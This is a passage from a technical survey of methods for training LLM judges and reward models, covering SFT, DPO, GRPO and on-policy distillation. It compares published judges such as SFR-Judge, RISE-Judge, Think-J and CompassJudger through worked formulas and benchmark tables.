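SFR-Judge comes in three sizes, and the largest starts from the same Llama model that served as the teacher. That judge learns from its own correct and incorrect evaluations, so any improvement has to come from the reference labels. The two smaller judges can also learn from a stronger model's reasoning.

### When all the evaluations agree

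If all 20 evaluations end in "A", there is no mistake to pair them with. How often this happens depends on the teacher and on the number of attempts. If each evaluation of an input is independently right with probability $q$, then the probability that $n$ evaluations all agree is

$$P(\text{all agree}) = q^n + (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.95$, 20 evaluations all agree 36% of the time, and eight all agree 66% of the time. With $q = 0.99$, the figures are 82% and 92%. So a better teacher produces fewer pairs to learn from, and the developer has to sample more to find them.

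An input is still useful when all its evaluations are right, because any of them can be an SFT target. The program can also make a label-only pair by writing in the wrong letter. It can't make a pair with critiques this way, because someone has to write a plausible argument for the wrong choice.

If none of the teacher's 20 evaluations matches the reference label, the judge has none to copy. The pair may be too difficult for the teacher, or the label may be wrong. The developer can discard the input, as Wang, Kulikov and colleagues did when none of a model's attempts matched the label, or pass it to another model.

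### RISE-Judge: keeping the teacher's failures for later

Yu and colleagues built a second training stage from the inputs on which GPT-4o failed the two-order test, discarding GPT-4o's evaluations of them. After SFT, the judge evaluated each of these inputs six times at a temperature of 0.9. A program used the reference labels to sort these evaluations into correct and incorrect, then paired correct ones with incorrect ones for DPO. Each stage used about 20,000 samples for the 32-billion-parameter judge. A 7-billion-parameter version needed about 40,000 for SFT and 33,000 for DPO.

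SFT teaches the judge the format and how to compare a pair of responses step by step, and the easier cases are enough for this. DPO then trains it to be more accurate on the harder cases. Because the judge wrote both evaluations in each preference pair, the worse one contains a mistake that this judge makes, in its own wording. If a separate teacher wrote them, DPO may train the judge to avoid errors it would never have made. Xu and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch is one reason an existing judge got worse on a reasoning benchmark after they trained it on another model's evaluations.

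The team also removed several shortcuts from the data. They arranged the pairs so that the better response was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. Their mathematics pairs used both solutions that the team had stitched together from individually graded steps and ordinary solutions from the MATH dataset. They made the better response equally likely to come from either source, since a judge could otherwise learn to recognise the stitched solutions instead of checking the mathematics. About one sample in five was ordinary chat with no judging, which helps the model keep its general abilities.

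Sorting inputs by whether the teacher agrees with the reference label also puts mislabelled pairs among the teacher's failures. Suppose the reference labels are right 90% of the time, the teacher is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 18% of pairs, and the reference label is wrong in half of those. Where they agree, only 1.2% of the labels are wrong. The SFT data, drawn from the agreements, would be very clean, but half the DPO pairs, drawn from the disagreements, would have the better and worse evaluations reversed.

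RISE-Judge's labels were probably much better than that. The mathematics labels depend on whether a solution is correct, and some of GPT-4o's failures came from changing its answer when the order of the responses changed, which suggests a difficult pair rather than a bad label. The DPO stage also made the judge more accurate, which would be surprising if half its pairs were reversed. But a developer who uses the method with noisier labels should have people check a sample of the failures before training on them.

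### Critiques written to fit a known label

A developer can ask the teacher for a mistake instead of waiting for one. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this to train a judge called Con-J, without a separate teacher. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, evaluated each pair of responses eight times and then trained on its own evaluations. Evaluations with the right label served as the better outputs in the preference data, and those with the wrong label or no clear preference served as the worse ones.

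When all eight evaluations favoured the same response, the team added hints to the prompt. One of their examples asks for the height of a box with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base of 16 square decimetres. The first answer is 6 decimetres, which is correct, and the second is 5. A prompt with a correct hint states that the first answer is better and asks for the reasons, while a prompt with an incorrect hint states that the second is better, so the model has to defend the claim that 96 divided by 16 is 5. The two outputs form a pair.

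Con-J trains on the ordinary prompt, without the hints, and uses the hinted evaluations as outputs, so it learns to write the correct evaluation and avoid the incorrect one without being told the answer. If the model didn't return the required format, the team asked it for the reasons alone and had a program attach the label. The procedure adds one hinted pair to every input, even if repeated sampling had already produced pairs for it. The hints seem to have mattered, since a version trained without them was less accurate in all three domains the team tested, by 11 points on creative writing.

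*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge for which a model wrote all the critiques in this way. The developers started from 16 public datasets, which supplied the labels. For each label they had a model write a short, clear critique arguing for it, and then a second critique arguing for a false label. The choice of false label depended on the task:

- For comparisons and yes/no checks, it was the opposite label.
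- If the true label was a tie, it was A or B at random.
- For ratings from 1 to 5, it was at least two points away, so a true score of 2 became a 4 or a 5.

In one sample, a novelist asks for help with a funny author's note for a comic mystery. The response is a dull paragraph that includes an admission of not knowing how to be humorous. The rubric covers humour and wit, and the true score is 1. The chosen evaluation points out that the response has no jokes or anecdotes. The rejected evaluation, written to justify a score of 3, praises the light-hearted tone and suggests taking the humour further.

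That rejected critique is rather weak, and others don't match their assigned labels at all. The developers found such mismatches in 23.7% of the rejected evaluations, compared with 0.8% of the chosen ones. They used another prompted model to find and remove the mismatched chosen evaluations. Mismatched rejected evaluations can also do harm. If a critique correctly explains why the response deserves a 1 but ends with a 3, DPO lowers the probability of the sound critique along with that of the wrong score.

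The final data contained 577,000 samples, 70% with critiques and 30% with labels alone. Before writing any critiques, the developers tried to remove poor data by running an existing reward model over four of the largest datasets and dropping low-scoring items. To test whether this helped, they trained on the filtered data and on random subsets of the same size. Filtering clearly helped with some datasets and did little for others, so they decided separately for each dataset whether to use it.

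Having a model write critiques for a given label takes two generations per input instead of 20, and easy inputs yield pairs as readily as difficult ones. But it removes a check on the human label. When a teacher evaluates a pair 20 times without a hint and never agrees with the annotator, the developer has a reason to recheck the label. A model that has been given the label will usually defend it. The 0.8% mismatch rate therefore shows that a model could argue for 99.2% of the human labels, not that those labels were right.

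A critique written for a given label may also leave out the evidence that would show which label is correct. A judge trained on such critiques may learn to write reasons that have little to do with its choices. Sampled critiques whose labels are correct by chance can cause the same problem, which a later section discusses.

### Responses written to fit a known label

All the methods so far need a labeled pair of responses. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues started with only users' instructions and built the responses so that they knew the label in advance. They had a model sort a large collection of real chatbot queries into categories and selected 20,582 that required reasoning.

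For each instruction, the model Mixtral 8x22B wrote a normal response. It then wrote a modified instruction, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and a good response to that. The second response counts as the worse one because it answers a question the user didn't ask. For the soft-boiled egg, the modified instruction might be about boiling an egg to slice into a salad, and the response would recommend twelve minutes. That response would be accurate and well written, but it wouldn't help someone who wants a soft yolk.

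Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also tried asking a model directly for a bad response, but the resulting judge scored about three points lower on RewardBench. Deliberately bad responses are probably too easy to spot, whereas to reject a good answer to a similar question, the judge has to check it against the instruction.

A model evaluated each pair up to 15 times, and the team kept one evaluation at random from those that picked the intended response. They shuffled the order of the responses, balanced the labels and used the results for SFT. Mixtral wrote the evaluations for the first round. In each later round, the judge from the previous round wrote them, and the team trained a fresh copy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the results. As the judge improved, more inputs had at least one correct evaluation, so the team expected the training set to grow and include harder cases.

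Keeping one correct evaluation out of 15 is a lenient filter. A model that guesses on a pair will almost certainly be right at least once, and even a model that is right only 10% of the time has a 79% chance of doing so ($1 - 0.9^{15}$). Many of the evaluations kept for difficult pairs could therefore be correct by chance, yet each counts as much in training as one from a pair where all 15 attempts were correct. Requiring a majority of the attempts to be correct would remove most of these chance successes, but also many of the difficult pairs.

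The constructed labels can also be wrong. If the modified instruction is too close to the original, the response to it may still serve the user well. The normal response attempts the right question, but nobody checks that it is correct. So the pairs should teach a judge to notice responses that miss the point better than they teach it to find calculation errors. The RewardBench results partly fit this. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% in the category with the most tests of instruction-following, and only from 78.5% to 81.0% in reasoning, even though the training data consisted of reasoning queries. But safety accuracy also rose by 22 points, which this explanation doesn't predict.

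### Training without a reference label

Sometimes the developer has only the teacher's own labels, as Chang and colleagues did with GPT-5's 73,000 annotations of how-to instructions. A filter that compares labels then removes nothing, because the teacher's label is also the reference. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority 83% of the time. If that rate held across all the annotations, a human majority would reject about 12,000 of the labels.

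Without a reference label, the developer can still check the teacher for consistency by swapping the order of the responses or looking for critiques that contradict their own labels. The developer can also collect several evaluations and use the most common label. This corrects occasional errors, but it makes the data worse on inputs where the teacher is usually wrong. If each of 20 evaluations is independently right with probability 0.7, the majority is right 95% of the time, but if that probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 13% of the time.

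A mistaken majority does more harm with DPO than with SFT. In the earlier example, 14 evaluations ended in "A" and six in "B". If B is in fact the better response and there is no reference label to show it, the 14 mistaken evaluations become the better outputs and the six correct ones become the worse outputs. SFT would train the judge to copy the mistaken evaluations, and DPO also trains it to avoid the correct ones.

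Labels from a different model can catch some of these errors. Part of SFR-Judge's training data had such labels, because UltraFeedback's scores came from GPT-4 and the new evaluations came from Llama. Filtering Llama's evaluations by GPT-4's scores keeps the cases where the two models agree. It can't remove errors they share, such as a bias toward long answers, and it treats GPT-4's scores as correct whenever the models disagree.

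A test set with labels from the same teacher won't reveal any of this, because a judge that has copied the teacher's errors scores well on it. The developer needs at least a small set of labels from people. Chang and colleagues had people check 200 examples, which was enough to estimate roughly how often their teacher was wrong, but too few to show which kinds of instruction it made mistakes on.

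## Which training method produces the most accurate judge?

No training method produces the most accurate judge in every published comparison, but judges trained on both good and bad evaluations are usually more accurate than those trained only on good ones. Letting the judge write its own evaluations during training often improves accuracy further, especially for reasoning, although the advantage over DPO can be small. Most of these comparisons cover only one or two base models.

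### What each method teaches

| Method | Who writes the evaluations | What the judge learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Usually the teacher, in advance | Good evaluations to copy |
| DPO | The teacher or the judge, in advance | Pairs of good and bad evaluations |
| Reinforcement learning | The judge, during training | A reward for each finished evaluation |
| On-policy distillation | The judge, during training | The teacher's probability for each token |

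DPO can reduce its loss while making the judge less likely to write the better evaluation, because the loss depends only on the gap between the better and the worse evaluation. Suppose training makes the better one 2.7 times less likely and the worse one 148 times less likely (factors of $e$ and $e^5$). With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss still drops from 0.69 to 0.51. To offset this, Wang and colleagues added the SFT loss on the better evaluation when they trained SFR-Judge. They reasoned that an evaluation with a correct label is nearly ideal, so the judge can learn to copy it. Yu and colleagues did the same for RISE-Judge, with a weight of 0.2 on the SFT term. "DPO" below usually means this combination.

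In reinforcement learning, the judge needs reference labels but no teacher. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the judge evaluate the same input several times and compares the results. Suppose the judge evaluates the egg question four times and the reference label is A. Three evaluations end in "A" and earn a reward of 1, and one ends in "B" and earns 0. GRPO gives each evaluation an advantage, which is its reward $R_i$ measured against the group's mean and standard deviation:

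$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct evaluation has an advantage of 0.58 and the incorrect one has −1.73. Training makes every token of the correct evaluations more likely and every token of the incorrect one less likely. If only one of the four had been correct, its advantage would have been 1.73, so a correct evaluation gets more weight when fewer of the others are correct. If all four are correct or all four are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that input.

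The full objective, which training maximises, limits how far each step can go:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the number of evaluations in the group, $|y_i|$ is the length of evaluation $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ in evaluation $i$ divided by its probability when the judge generated the group. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a token from a correct evaluation more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further benefit. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, as $\beta$ does in DPO.

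The same advantage applies to the whole evaluation, so GRPO can't tell which sentence led to the right or wrong label. On-policy distillation gives a separate signal for each token. The judge writes an evaluation, and the teacher reads it and reports how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. ("On-policy" means that the text comes from the model in training.) The signal for a token is

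$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the judge has written "Response B is better because it is more" and next writes "detailed", to which it gave a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives that word only 0.1, the signal is ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79, and training makes the word less likely. This method corrects the judge on text it wrote itself, whereas SFT trains it only on the teacher's text. But the developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, and this form of the method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out many commercial teachers.

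### Good evaluations alone, or good and bad together

Wang and colleagues trained several versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out one ingredient at a time. The full version used all 680,000 pairs.

| Training | Comparisons (7 benchmarks) | Yes/no checks (2) | Ratings, correlation (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
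| SFT and DPO, no label-only pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, no reconstruction pairs | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| SFT and DPO, all pairs | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

Training the judge only to copy good evaluations produced most of the improvement in ratings, but it added just 1.9 points on comparisons, where the full method added 9.6. The reconstruction task, in which the judge works back from an evaluation to the responses, took up 15% of the data but added only 0.6 points on comparisons and slightly lowered the correlation for ratings.

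Yu and colleagues report that RISE-Judge-32B reached an accuracy on RewardBench of 87.7% with SFT alone, 91.8% with DPO alone and 92.7% with both. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 87.0% without judge training. The 0.7-point gap between the Instruct model and the SFT-only judge understates the effect of SFT, because that judge started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which has not been through general instruction training. About 20,000 SFT samples were enough to bring the Base model slightly above the Instruct model. The DPO-only judge started from the Instruct model instead.

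The data also differed, because the DPO pairs came from cases GPT-4o had failed. Harder examples may therefore explain part of the larger gain from DPO. SFR-Judge is better evidence for the value of bad evaluations, while RISE-Judge mainly shows that 20,000 difficult pairs can still improve a judge after SFT.

### Few tokens carry the decision

Leaving the label-only pairs out of SFR-Judge's training data lowered its accuracy on comparisons by 4.6 points, even though they made up only 15% of the data and the judge wrote critiques in the tests.

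Long critiques dilute the training signal for the choice between two responses because most of their words would fit either verdict. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the two responses describe how technology has changed work. According to the critique, both follow the instruction, B is more detailed, and A is a good overview without B's depth. The verdict is B.

A judge trained on critiques learns little from the final verdict letter, because once the critique has said that A lacks depth, "B" is almost certain to follow. The decision came earlier, when the critique began comparing the responses on depth. When the training example contains only a label, the judge has to make the whole decision when it predicts the letter.

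Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, dealt with the same problem by adding a loss for the label. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, evaluated each input eight times, setting out the user's needs and the strengths and weaknesses of each response before choosing. The team kept the evaluations with correct labels and trained Qwen2.5 models on them with SFT. The best of their additional losses looks only at the token that states the choice:

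$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log p_{\text{correct}} + \log p_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

With $\gamma = 10$, the loss reaches zero only when the correct label is about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 72.1% on four benchmarks with this loss and 69.9% without it. About two-thirds of the improvement came from one benchmark, RMB, where accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9%. A DPO-like loss on the same token gave 69.5%, but that loss did not compare whole evaluations, so the result is only weak evidence about DPO in general.

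Zhang and colleagues derive their method from reinforcement learning and call the correct label a verifiable reward. In practice, the method is closer to SFT with extra weight on the answer, because the teacher writes all the evaluations in advance and the judge never generates its own during training. They also keep only the label's term in the derivation, arguing that the reward depends only on the label. Standard reinforcement learning would credit the critique too, since it influences which label follows.

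### Reinforcement learning on the same data

To compare SFT, DPO and GRPO, Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics and logic problems. For SFT and DPO, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 evaluations of each pair, and for GRPO the judge wrote 32 of its own. They tested the results on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, and their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483. Each pair contains one right and one wrong response, and the judge must pick the right one in both orders, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

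| Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond CompassJudger-7B | 49.1% | 37.7% |
| SFT | 42.9% | 33.0% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 38.8% |
| GRPO | 52.0% | 41.3% |
| GRPO with both orders in one group (J4R) | 56.9% | 45.0% |

SFT on a larger model's evaluations made the judge worse on both tests. Plain GRPO improved it, though the gain on JudgeBench was only ten pairs. A change meant to reduce position bias produced the larger gain.

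Suppose a judge always picks the first response. Its evaluations are all correct when the better response comes first and all wrong when the better response comes second. If each order has its own group, the rewards within a group are identical, so every advantage is zero and GRPO can't correct the bias. Xu and colleagues therefore put 16 evaluations from each order in one group. The correct evaluations now have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1, so training pushes the judge away from picking the first response when it is the worse one. They add this pooled advantage to the ordinary one for each order. The pooled advantage alone did not help, leaving JudgeBench accuracy at 49.1%. With both, the judge kept its choice when the responses swapped places on 81% of JudgeBench pairs, up from 69%.

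Specialising reduced accuracy on HHH, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, from 83.3% to 77.8%. When the team started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker evaluator, the same training improved both reasoning and chat. Prompted reasoning models were far more accurate than any of these small judges. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 83.7% on JudgeBench.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller difference between DPO and GRPO in *Think-J*. They first used SFT on 707 preference pairs with explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They cut R1's long reasoning and kept only its short final explanation, because they thought one key difference usually decides a comparison. For the main training they used HelpSteer2 preferences, which brought the total to about 9,800 samples.

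Each DPO pair combines the judge's evaluation of an input with a separate critic's argument for the opposite label. The critic's argument was the bad evaluation when the judge was right and the good one when the judge was wrong. The table gives the results on RewardBench.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| SFT on the 707 starter samples | 76.5% | 80.0% |
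| SFT on all the data | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| SFT and DPO | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |

Learning from bad evaluations raised accuracy by 8.4 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen. Switching from DPO to GRPO added only 0.9 points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. When the pairs were sampled from the judge alone, with no critic, DPO reached 81.2% for Llama and 81.7% for Qwen, so part of DPO's success came from having an opposing argument for every input.

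Huang and colleagues also compared GRPO with other reinforcement learning algorithms, but that ranking is hard to trust because Reinforce++ and GRPO have identical scores in every category on Llama, which looks like a copying error.

One plausible reason DPO gave mixed results with CompassJudger-7B but worked well in Think-J is who wrote the training evaluations. Xu and colleagues used evaluations by a model from a different family. In Think-J, the judge itself wrote at least one evaluation in each pair, and in RISE-Judge it wrote both. SFR-Judge-8B learned well from another model's evaluations, but that teacher was a larger Llama of the same generation. If this explanation is right, some of GRPO's advantage in J4R comes from using the judge's own text, and DPO could get that part of the gain with less compute. The experiment still needed is to run DPO on J4R's data with evaluations that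 CompassJudger-7B wrote. The tests also differ, and J4R's are much harder for these models than RewardBench.

Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the exact reward. Think-J deducted half a point for output in the wrong format, and removing this penalty lowered the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge from 90.5% to 79.4%. When the judge scored both responses and its reward depended on the gap between the scores, accuracy fell by about three points on both smaller models. The team observed that a judge tends to push its scores to the extremes under such rewards.

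### Using the methods in sequence

A developer can combine training methods. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, on a dataset of about 16,000 samples. The SFT stage taught the judge to follow a rubric. The DPO pairs were meant to teach it to ignore irrelevant factors such as length, order and formatting. GRPO then rewarded the judge for comparisons that matched the two responses' reference scores, and for ratings close to the reference rating.

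On a test set with human labels, the full judge agreed with people on 76.8% of cases, against 69.6% for the untrained model. Agreement was 74.1% without the SFT stage, 75.7% without DPO and 74.5% without GRPO. Each stage therefore helped, but the drops of 1.1 to 2.7 points give little basis for ranking the methods. Each stage also had its own data, so each drop reflects the loss of both the method and its data.

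Yang and colleagues also report macro-F1, which makes the stages look far more important than plain agreement does. On their own benchmark, the full judge's macro-F1 is 67.6%. Removing any one stage lowers it to between 57.9% and 59.7%, about the same as the untrained model's 59.5%, but lowers plain agreement by only about three points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to wins for A, wins for B and ties, and ties made up only 3.9% of the comparisons sampled for the dataset. If ties are as rare in the benchmark, a few dozen items determine a third of the score.

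The GRPO stage was meant to make the judge's ratings and comparisons consistent, so that the response with the higher rating also wins the comparison. Agreement between the two rose only from 60.6% in the untrained model to 65.5% after all three training stages.

### Correcting the judge token by token

On-policy distillation is the newest of the four methods for training judges. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it without a stronger teacher. In the training set, HelpSteer3-Preference, a human annotator explains in a sentence or two why one response is better. The judge writes an evaluation without seeing this explanation. A copy of the same model, with the explanation in its prompt, then serves as the teacher by computing probabilities for the tokens in the evaluation.

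This addresses a gap in GRPO, which doesn't indicate which criterion the judge should have considered. In 102 evaluations that Hong and colleagues analysed, tokens that named or defined criteria made up 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the difference between the two copies. The difference per token was about four times as large for these tokens as for the rest.

The teacher copy corrects the judge by making it either less certain or more certain of the next word. In one evaluation of a story, the judge gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as the next criterion. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, so the teacher copy spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". In another case, the judge did not clearly favour any criterion, but the teacher copy gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97. Hong and colleagues suspected that making the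 judge more certain leads it to memorise particular words. They measured how much more certain the teacher copy was than the judge at each token, and trained only on the 30% of tokens where this difference was lowest.

They compared the results with a judge trained by Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, neither of which closely resembles the training data.

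| Test | Dr. GRPO | Distillation, all tokens | Distillation, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |

Distillation did better on tasks where the hard part is deciding what matters, and reinforcement learning did better on mathematics, where a correct answer is the obvious criterion. Safety fits this pattern less well. The choice of tokens also mattered. Training on a random 30% of tokens gave 79.6%, compared with 79.2% for the 30% where the teacher copy's certainty had increased most.

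Both judges trained on the same pairs, but only the distilled judge received the written reasons. The experiment therefore shows that the reasons are useful, but it doesn't show that distillation would beat reinforcement learning if both had the same information. The 30% share was also the best of four settings on the same benchmarks used for the final scores, so its scores may be slightly inflated.

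In a further test, each judge picked the best of eight creative responses through a series of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference responses. Winners picked by the judge trained on selected tokens had a success rate of 63.2%, compared with 55.6% for those picked by the Dr. GRPO judge. The test involved no policy training, but a later section covers the gpt-oss-120b study, which compares distillation with reinforcement learning alone when a policy trains against the judge.

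*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of on-policy distillation to combine several specialised judges. The team began with a problem in reinforcement learning on mixed data, which is that training on one subject can lower accuracy in another. On RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics reached 96.4% in mathematics, but this fell to 92.6% as the team added code and then safety data. Training on mathematics also lowered the model's safety accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%, and adding the safety data then raised it to 82.2%.

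They therefore trained three separate teachers with GRPO, for mathematics, code and safety, and then trained one judge from the original model. The teacher for each subject provides a training signal for every token of the judge's evaluations in that subject. Evaluations in some subjects are longer and would otherwise dominate the training, so the method fixes each subject's share. The teachers can also receive written criteria that the judge does not, such as a reminder to check for needless refusals.

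Across eight benchmarks and two base models, the combined judge's average score was 4.6% to 5.6% higher than that of a judge trained with reinforcement learning on mixed data. These are relative gains, so a baseline of 75% would rise by about four points. In some subjects the combined judge surpassed its specialised teacher. The method requires three reinforcement learning runs before distillation starts, so it makes sense only if the judge has to cover subjects that interfere with one another.

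### How much data does a judge need?

RISE-Judge-32B, trained on 40,000 samples, and SFR-Judge-70B, trained on 680,000, both scored 92.7% on RewardBench. Yu and colleagues cite this as evidence that their method, RISE-Judge, is efficient, but the judges started from different base models. In the same comparison, RISE-Judge's base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 87.0% without judge training, and SFR-Judge's, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored 84.0%, so SFR-Judge had to improve more to reach the same score. The judges also had different teachers, and RISE-Judge learned only to compare responses, while SFR-Judge also learned to rate them and check requirements. Equal scores on one benchmark of comparisons can't show whether the additional 640,000 samples were wasted.

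RISE-Judge's accuracy also doesn't always carry over to other tests. On JudgeBench, where Xu and colleagues required a judge to choose the correct response in both orders, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 46.9% and a prompted GPT-4o scored 50.3%. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that users prefer more detail when both responses are correct, RISE-Judge-32B lost 10.7 points on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, far more than CompassJudger-2 did. Such a large drop is surprising in a judge trained on deliberately varied prompts, although the instruction might reasonably change a few verdicts.

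Experiments within one project are more informative than comparisons between projects. Yu and colleagues trained twelve versions of their judge with up to 20,000 SFT samples and 40,000 DPO pairs. More data generally helped, but going from 20,000 to 40,000 DPO pairs made no clear difference on RewardBench.

Think-J has the cleanest test of data quality because it holds the number of samples and the base model fixed. Huang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on 1,000 random samples from one of two sources. The judge scored 68.3% on RewardBench after training on chatbot conversations with noisy preference labels, no better than the untrained model's 68.8%. It scored 75.4% after training on a carefully checked preference dataset. Choosing 1,000 samples from the checked dataset that the model had previously got wrong raised the score only slightly, to 76.1%, and choosing those with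 the longest explanations lowered it to 74.2%.

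## Does the written critique make the judge better?

Writing a critique before the label makes a judge's ratings noticeably more accurate, but its comparisons only slightly more accurate. Most statements in a good judge's critiques are true. But judges often pick the right response for the wrong reason, and training that rewards only the label can make this more common. Several methods from 2026 reward the reasons too, which improves the reasons and usually the labels.

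A judge can choose the right label even when its critique is false or doesn't justify the choice. For the egg question, a judge might write that response A is shorter and end with "A". The label is right and the statement is true, but brevity isn't what makes A better. Another judge might write that six minutes gives a hard yolk, which is false and favors the other response, and still end with "A".

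### Accuracy with and without a critique

The simplest test is to run one judge both ways. SFR-Judge can skip the critique because some of its training pairs contained only labels. Wang and colleagues report these averages, with the critique first and without it second:

| Judge | Comparisons | Ratings (correlation) | Yes/no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-8B | 81.0% / 80.1% | 0.68 / 0.58 | 85.4% / 85.0% |
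| SFR-Judge-12B | 81.5% / 81.0% | 0.70 / 0.63 | 84.1% / 84.0% |
| SFR-Judge-70B | 84.3% / 83.6% | 0.76 / 0.67 | 85.6% / 85.6% |

Their explanation is that when the judge compares two responses, each provides context for the other, whereas to rate a single response the judge has to work out what a good one would look like. The experiment measures only the benefit of writing a critique while judging. A judge that skips the critique may still have learned from the critiques in its training data.

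Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, gave critiques to reward models, which output only a score. They used 5,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. Another model (the critic) wrote a short paragraph on the helpfulness and correctness of each response, and the reward model trained on the response followed by the critique. The same critic also wrote critiques of the test responses. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions for three starting models.

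| Critic | Llama 2 7B (base) | Command 35B (base) | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

Good critiques helped the two base models a lot, but a weak critic made the smaller one worse. Command R had already trained on a large amount of preference data, and every critic lowered its accuracy on these questions. But on the hardest chat questions, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised Command R's accuracy from 73.9% to 82.5%.

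The benefit also shrank as the data grew. With Command R+ as the critic, it was largest between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs and had nearly vanished by 200,000. But training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques worked better than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques. The team concludes that one strong critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs.

That figure probably overstates the benefit of critiques, because GPT-4 Turbo also commented on every test response, so the reward model could rely on its judgement. To check for this kind of reliance, the team asked Command R+ to score the test responses directly from 0 to 10. It ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, far fewer than the reward models that read its critiques. Guessing would get 50%, so Command R+ probably gave many pairs equal scores, which counted as failures. The check is therefore weak evidence of how much of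 the reward model's accuracy came from the critic.

Critic-RM, another method from 2024, needs no outside critic. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had a Llama model write several critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. They kept a pair of responses only if the one people preferred had the higher average score. The same model then improved the remaining critiques, either by summarising several into one or by rating them and keeping the best.

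The final model learns to write a critique and then give a score, with a loss that combines the two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \ell_{\text{critique}} + (1-\lambda)\, \ell_{\text{reward}}$$

Reward models tend to overfit when they see the same pairs repeatedly, while critique writing benefits from many varied examples. The weight $\lambda$ therefore stays at 1 until the last pass through the data and then gradually falls, so the model does not learn to score until then. Yu, Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted judges.

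### The case for judges that give only a label

Skywork-Critic, a family of judges trained without critiques, slightly outscores SFR-Judge on RewardBench, by 93.3% to 92.7% at 70 billion parameters and 89.0% to 88.7% at 8 billion. But SFR-Judge does better on average across Wang and colleagues' seven comparison benchmarks, where its 70B model scores 84.3% and Skywork-Critic's scores 80.0%. SFR-Judge-70B averages 83.6% even when it skips the critique, so writing critiques during the test explains little of its lead. Two of the largest gaps are on a benchmark with custom criteria and one that allows ties, which suggests that SFR-Judge's broader training matters more.

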